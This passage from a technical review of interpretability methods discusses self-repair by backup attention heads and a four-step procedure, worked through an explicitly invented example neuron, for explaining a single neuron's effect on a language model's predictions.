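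A component that is silent in ordinary runs is hard to find, because removing it alone has no effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, search for such backups by removing the main components first. They score every other component by

score = effect of removing it once the main components are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

If removing a component changes the output by 0.02 in the intact model and by 0.30 once the main components are gone, its score is the difference, 0.28. A component whose removal has no effect in either case scores 0. Measurements on the intact model alone can't always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues prove this by constructing a case where the two look identical until the main components are removed.

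They tried the method on GPT-2 Small with sentences like those Dahiya and Blondin used, where John gives a drink to someone and the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified three heads that copy the right name and eight backups for them. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

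The scores ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads whose loss did about as much damage. Scores from those removals identified the backups no better than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. When they kept the normalisation scale fixed, the method's accuracy rose to 98%, so a change of scale can't explain why the backups stood out.

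To check that the backups protect the prediction, the researchers removed the main heads and held the backups at their ordinary output. This took away a further 0.57 of the lead. The evidence outside this example is weaker. The scores and the measured repair agreed in direction in eleven of twelve other tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. The study covers only attention heads, so it doesn't show how often neurons have such backups.

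### How much each kind of repair contributes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured released opposition and backups in the same experiment. They used similar sentences about two people and removed heads that retrieve the right name. The resulting fall in that name's lead is

fall = contribution removed − release − backup − normalisation

Release is the change in copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a name the model is already predicting. Backup is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Backup contributed 0.51 and release 0.32, and most of the rest came from normalisation.

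They then removed similar amounts of direct contribution from six Pythia models. The figures below are in logits, and a negative fall means the correct name's lead grew.

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Release | Backup | Normalisation | Fall in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
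| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered the whole loss, the smallest mostly through release and the next two almost entirely through backup. The three larger models recovered less than half, partly because they had less suppression to release. In ordinary runs, the suppressing heads lowered the right name's lead by about 25% of its final size in the smallest model, and only about 5% in the largest.

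Backups still mattered in the larger models. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads at their ordinary output in the 12-billion-parameter model, the lead fell by a further 0.30 logits. Yet the net response of all the remaining heads, apart from the suppressing ones, had been only 0.07. Perhaps some heads helped while others made the damage worse, but they haven't tested this.

Repair also followed a less drastic change than ablation. Reducing the precision of the weights in ten heads of the smallest model left the heads working but less accurate. Their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.54. This partly answers Rushing and Nanda's concern that ablation can put a model into states no text would produce, so that some apparent repair might be an accident of the method.

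### Backups and released opposition

Backups and released opposition can both contribute to self-repair. The best evidence that both occur comes from another of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, which blocked the retrieval heads' output from reaching selected later heads but let it reach the rest of the model. The suppressing heads still reduced their opposition, so they must respond directly to what the retrieval heads write. The backups hardly responded, so they seem to react to changes elsewhere in the model that follow the loss of the retrieval heads.

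Some of the disagreement is also about terminology. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on the names task in GPT-2 Small and found that seven of the ten later heads they could test followed their law. All seven were counterweights, and the known copy-suppression head was by far the strongest. But earlier research had classed five of the seven as backups, and Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group support the right name even in the intact model.

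A counterweight is any component with a negative γ, whether or not it opposes the answer. For example, the attention component from Mistral-7B in the table supports the verdict in the ordinary run and supports it more when the signal is gone. Its numbers are equally consistent with releasing opposition and with being a backup that is always partly active. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, too, the backups' response grew gradually as more of the main heads were removed. It remains uncertain how many components are completely inactive until something else fails.

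Suppose a neuron directly adds 1.5 to its word's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5. If a later component always subtracts two thirds of what the neuron adds, the ablation correctly measures the neuron's net effect in ordinary runs, which is 0.5. Halving the neuron's activation would then lower the logit by 0.25. This kind of cancellation can also weaken the correlation between the neuron's activation and the next token.

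A backup might instead add 1 to the logit only when the neuron is completely absent. In an ordinary run, the backup would add nothing and the neuron would supply the full 1.5. Removing the neuron would lower the logit by only 0.5, while halving its activation would lower it by 0.75. The neuron's activation could therefore be a good guide to the logit even though ablation makes the neuron look unimportant.

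Miller and Neo's patching result for the " an" neuron includes the effects of any changes in the four layers after it, but they didn't measure those changes. If some of those layers counteracted the neuron, its direct effect was larger than the 50% recovery suggests.

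## How can the explanations be told apart for a given neuron?

A researcher can test the explanations on a single neuron in four steps, starting with easy observations and ending with removing several components at once.

The neuron and all the numbers in this example are invented. The neuron is in layer 20 of a 24-layer model. Its congruence is 2 with " tea" and 1.6 with " coffee". Dividing by the scale, which is 4, shows that each unit of activation directly adds 0.5 to the logit of " tea" and 0.4 to the logit of " coffee". A researcher runs the model on 10,000 positions in ordinary text about food. The neuron is active at 400 of them, with an average activation of 4, and " tea" is the top prediction at 200.

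### Step 1: Compare the activation with four targets

At every position, the researcher records the neuron's activation and four facts about " tea":

- its logit, minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary
- its lead over its strongest rival
- its probability
- whether it ranks first

No single target is enough to tell the explanations apart. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. For example, it takes a token from 15% to 57%, but from 0.15% only to 1.1%. The token's logit lead over a rival avoids this problem, but it can grow because the rival got weaker, and it doesn't change when a component raises both tokens' logits equally.

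The choice between probability and logit difference as a metric can change which parts of a model look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. On one measure of relative importance, the last token of the subject scored 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. They also argue that probability can overlook components that work against the answer. If a token's probability is already 0.1%, a component that lowers its logit can reduce that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points.

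The researcher then correlates the activation with each target, first over the whole sample and then only where the neuron is active. Selecting positions where " tea" is likely would be a mistake, because if the neuron is inactive at such a position, something else must be supporting " tea". A sample chosen this way therefore makes the neuron and the rest of the model appear to oppose each other.

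| What the activation tracks | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| None of the four | Other neurons and heads vary much more than this neuron, or later layers cancel its output |
| The logit, but not the lead or the probability | The rival's logit rises too, or the neuron changes the scale |
| The logit and the lead, but not the probability | The probability is close to 0 or 1 at most positions |
| Everything except whether the token ranks first | The neuron helps, but seldom by enough to decide the prediction |

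To tell the rivals explanation from the scale explanation, the researcher can check whether the neuron's activation also tracks the entropy of the prediction. When Baroni and colleagues removed the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the entropy changed by a much larger proportion than the loss. So a neuron whose activation tracks entropy closely but barely tracks the lead is probably acting through the scale.

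Where the invented neuron is active, its activation has a correlation of 0.71 with the logit of " tea", but only 0.12 with that token's lead, 0.18 with its probability and 0.10 with whether it ranks first. The activation doesn't track entropy. This suggests that the logit of a competing token rises too. The obvious candidate is " coffee", since each unit of activation directly adds only 0.1 to the lead of " tea" over " coffee".

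### Step 2: Split the logit where the neuron is wrong

The neuron is active at 120 of the 200 positions where the model predicts " tea" and inactive at the other 80, which are misses. It is also active at 280 positions where the model predicts a different token, which are false alarms. For both the misses and the false alarms, the researcher uses direct logit attribution to split the logit of " tea" into contributions from each component, then compares the average contributions with those for the 120 correct cases.

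| Average contribution to the logit of " tea" | Correct cases | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Other neurons up to layer 20 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Attention heads | 4.0 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Neurons in later layers | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Logit of " tea" | 10.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Logit of the strongest rival | 9.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |

Attention heads add 1.3 more in the misses than in the correct cases, while other neurons add slightly less. Heads therefore explain the misses better than a group of similar neurons does. If the other neurons had added the extra 1.3, the researcher would next check whether it came from a few of them or from hundreds.

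At the false alarms, " tea" has nearly the same logit as in the correct cases, but the rival's logit is 1.8 higher. The rival is " coffee" at 260 of the 280 positions. Later neurons subtract as much in the correct cases as at the false alarms, so there is no sign that cancellation decides which word the model ranks first.

Grouping the components like this helps because individual contributors change so much from one prediction to the next. In eleven models, Oskin listed the components that supply 90% of each prediction's net logit. Between 71% and 82% of the distinct components appeared in the list for only one prediction, so a neuron that stands out at one miss may be irrelevant at the others. Between 22% and 40% of the listed components were attention channels, so a search limited to neurons would miss a large part of the explanation. Oskin also found that confident predictions depend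 on fewer components, so the groups should have similar levels of confidence.

### Step 3: Change the activation and watch the later layers

The attribution shows that later neurons subtract 1.0 when the neuron is active and 0.2 at the misses, but it can't show whether they respond to the neuron or to something else in the text. To find out, the researcher changes the activation at the same positions and runs the model twice. In one run, all later components keep their original outputs. In the other, they can respond. Raising the invented neuron's activation from 2 to 6 gives these changes:

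| | " tea" | " coffee" | Lead of " tea" over " coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later components frozen | +2.0 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Later components free | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Response of later layers | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Later layers cancel 40% of what the neuron adds to " tea", but they lower " coffee" by the same amount, so the lead doesn't change. If they canceled much more at the false alarms than in the correct cases, cancellation would explain some of the errors. Equal effects in the two runs would mean that the later layers have no net response, and a larger effect in the free run would mean that they amplify the neuron's effect.

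The frozen run should still allow the final normalisation to change. Any difference between the run's result and activation × congruence ÷ scale is then due to the scale. Stolfo and colleagues used this comparison to identify entropy neurons.

Freezing one later component while changing a neuron shows how much of the response to that change passes through the component. Yao and colleagues did this with the neurons that help Pythia-1b make verbs agree with their subjects. They changed a neuron at the subject, then repeated the change while fixing the information that one attention head carried away from that position. They attributed the resulting drop in the effect to the route through that head.

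The new activations should be values that the neuron reaches in similar text. The later neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied responded in a nearly straight line only within the natural range. Large changes also make a component's effect depend more on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this dependence for attention heads by patching in both directions. If prompt A calls for the answer and prompt B doesn't, then

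interaction = effect of putting B's activation into A's run − effect of putting A's activation into B's run

where the first effect is how far the answer's score falls and the second is how far it rises. For six heads in GPT-2 Small, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far they moved the activation.

The interaction also affects which heads look important. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the head rankings from the two patching directions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. Miller and Neo patched the " an" neuron in only one direction, from the apple run into the lemon run. Those prompts differ by a single word, so the interaction may be small, but patching in the other direction would test this.

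### Step 4: Remove the neuron and its partners together

The researcher still has to test whether other components would replace the neuron if it were removed. The candidates are the two heads in layer 22 that supplied most of the extra support at the misses in Step 2. The researcher removes the neuron alone, the two heads alone, and then all three together, each time measuring the lead of " tea" over the highest-scoring word that isn't a hot drink. The lead over " coffee" would be a poor measure because the neuron barely affects the choice between " tea" and " coffee".

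| Removed in the correct cases | Fall in the lead |
|---|---|
| The neuron | 0.7 |
| The two heads | 0.3 |
| All three | 1.5 |

In Step 3, each unit of activation added 0.3 to the lead with the later layers free, so removing an activation of 4 should lower the lead by 1.2. It falls by only 0.7, so something restored 0.5. Removing the neuron and the two heads separately lowers the lead by a total of 1.0, but removing them together lowers it by 1.5, so the heads must have supplied the missing 0.5 when only the neuron was removed. This didn't show up in Step 3 because the activation never came close to zero there.

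If the fall from removing the neuron and the heads together equalled the sum of the falls from removing each separately, they would be contributing independently. A smaller combined fall might mean that the heads, which are in a later layer, depend on what the neuron writes, since removing the neuron alone would then remove part of the heads' contribution. Removing random components from the same layers provides a comparison.

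Real models show both kinds of departure from a simple sum. In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main name-copying heads and their eight backups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the opposite in the same model and task. Removing all 144 heads lowered the right name's lead by 3.68, less than the drop of about 4.7 from removing only the 26 heads in the known circuit. Presumably some of the other heads reduce that lead.

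Evidence for neurons is scarcer. In the models where two neurons encode a true-or-false judgment, Ahmad and colleagues found that changing both neurons affected later components more than changing either one alone. For small changes, the effect of changing both was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since one neuron and ten suspects have 2,048 combinations. The method Gong and colleagues use needs only 22 runs, two for each suspect and two shared.

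The four steps give a fairly complete account of the invented neuron. Most of its false alarms occur because it also promotes " coffee", and most of its misses occur because attention heads supply " tea" without it. Later layers cancel 40% of its effect on the logit, but this seldom changes which word the model ranks first. There is no sign that other neurons cause either kind of error.

### Raw logits and replacement values

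Step 4 could give the wrong answer if the researcher looked only at the raw logit of " tea". Removing components can move all the logits together, partly because the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number. If removing the neuron also raised every logit by 1, the raw logit of " tea" would rise by 0.3 even though its lead fell by 0.7, so the neuron would wrongly appear to make " tea" less likely.

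Oskin also found these contradictions in models other than GPT-2, much more often in some than in others. The table shows the share of cases in which the raw logit and the lead over the strongest competing token moved in opposite directions, at the median and worst numbers of components removed.

| Model | Typical logit of the predicted token | Disagreement, median | Disagreement, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
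| Main model trained for the study | 12.3 | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23.6 | 5% | 17% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 5.3 | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-2 | −77.8 | 39% | 45% |

In GPT-2 and OLMo-2, removing more components sometimes appeared to do less damage when measured by the raw logit, but never when measured by the lead. A researcher who tested only Oskin's main model could easily conclude that the choice of measure doesn't matter.

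The value that replaces the activation also matters. Zero works for the tea neuron because the neuron is usually inactive. Its average activation over the whole sample is 0.16, which is close to zero, but its average over the positions where it is active is 4, so using that value would remove almost nothing from a typical correct case. For a gated neuron whose activations run from −6 to 3, zero is an ordinary value near the middle of the range.

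A replacement taken from a random text may change almost nothing or reverse the signal. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, these outcomes are +1 and −1, and an even mix of the two has a variance of 1. They measured higher variances, between 1.35 and 2.48, so one random replacement per text is a poor way to measure how strongly a neuron affects the output.

This fits with Oskin's finding that the replacement value made little difference to which predictions changed. Any of the usual replacements removes a large contribution, so the prediction often changes whichever one the researcher uses. The exact size of the effect depends more on the choice of replacement.

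### What the strongest examples leave out

A list of the texts that most strongly activate a neuron contains no misses, because the neuron is inactive at every miss. The list also leaves out most false alarms. For the tea neuron, the top 20 positions would cover only 5% of the positions where it is active. This is why Miller and Neo followed up Neuroscope's 20 examples with ten million tokens of text.

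Moderate activations can occur on different content from strong ones. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, describe a unit in Llama-3.2-3B that they associate with science and technology news. The unit took typical values on articles about computer chips. Near the top of its range, the articles mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for wireless internet, and near the bottom they included one about marathon runners. The unit is an entry in a layer's output vector, not an MLP neuron, and the articles are selected examples. An MLP neuron could still respond to different content at different activation levels, and a list of its strongest activations would not show this.

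People also find patterns in top examples too easily. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. They collected the sentences with the highest values on single entries of the model's final-layer vectors. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of sets collected the same way for random directions and 14% of random sets of sentences. One entry received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text. These results also concern final-layer vectors, not neurons.

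A simple remedy is to sample texts from every part of the activation range. Gerstner and Schütze note that OpenAI's Transformer Debugger does this for neurons in small models, showing examples from bands such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. Gerstner and Schütze's own tool for gated neurons keeps 16 texts for each combination of signs, which let them find the contexts where the "again" neuron promotes its word.

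### What activates a unit and what it does

Even a good sample of texts shows only when a unit is active, and the unit's effect on the output can be quite different from what those texts suggest. The clearest measurements of this difference come from features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a model's internal vectors by adding up the output vectors of the few features active at a time.

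Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. Both start with the 20 tokens whose unembedding vectors best match the feature's output vector. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they greatly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated

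output score = change in (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

for the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. A feature scores close to 1 if amplifying it makes one of its tokens almost certain.

In Gemma-2, features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.822 for "primary" and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". So the feature's output vector pointed towards "primary", but later layers used it to predict "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808 for "hair", and amplifying it moderately produced coherent sentences about hair.

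High input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. But the layer isn't a sufficient guide, because even among later features, selecting those with high output scores raised the average number of related tokens in a generated text from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

These scores don't directly measure how well an activation predicts the next token. The " an" neuron tracks " an" well, but its input score would be close to zero because it fires at "picked", one position earlier. Arad and colleagues used a single neutral prompt, which could miss a feature that affects the output only in particular contexts.

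Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, instead amplified features in texts that already activate them. Their program describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are related. In their example, a feature responds to words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Among features for which both descriptions passed their tests, 70.7% had descriptions that were not equivalent in meaning. The exact share is uncertain because language models did much of the judging and features that were hard to describe were left out.

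Both studies concern learned features, so their percentages don't apply to neurons. But the same problem exists for at least one neuron, the "again" neuron, whose output weights point towards "again" while both sets of input weights point away from it. Gerstner and Schütze couldn't tell from the weights alone whether the neuron would be active where "again" was plausible or where it was implausible, and had to examine its activations on real text.
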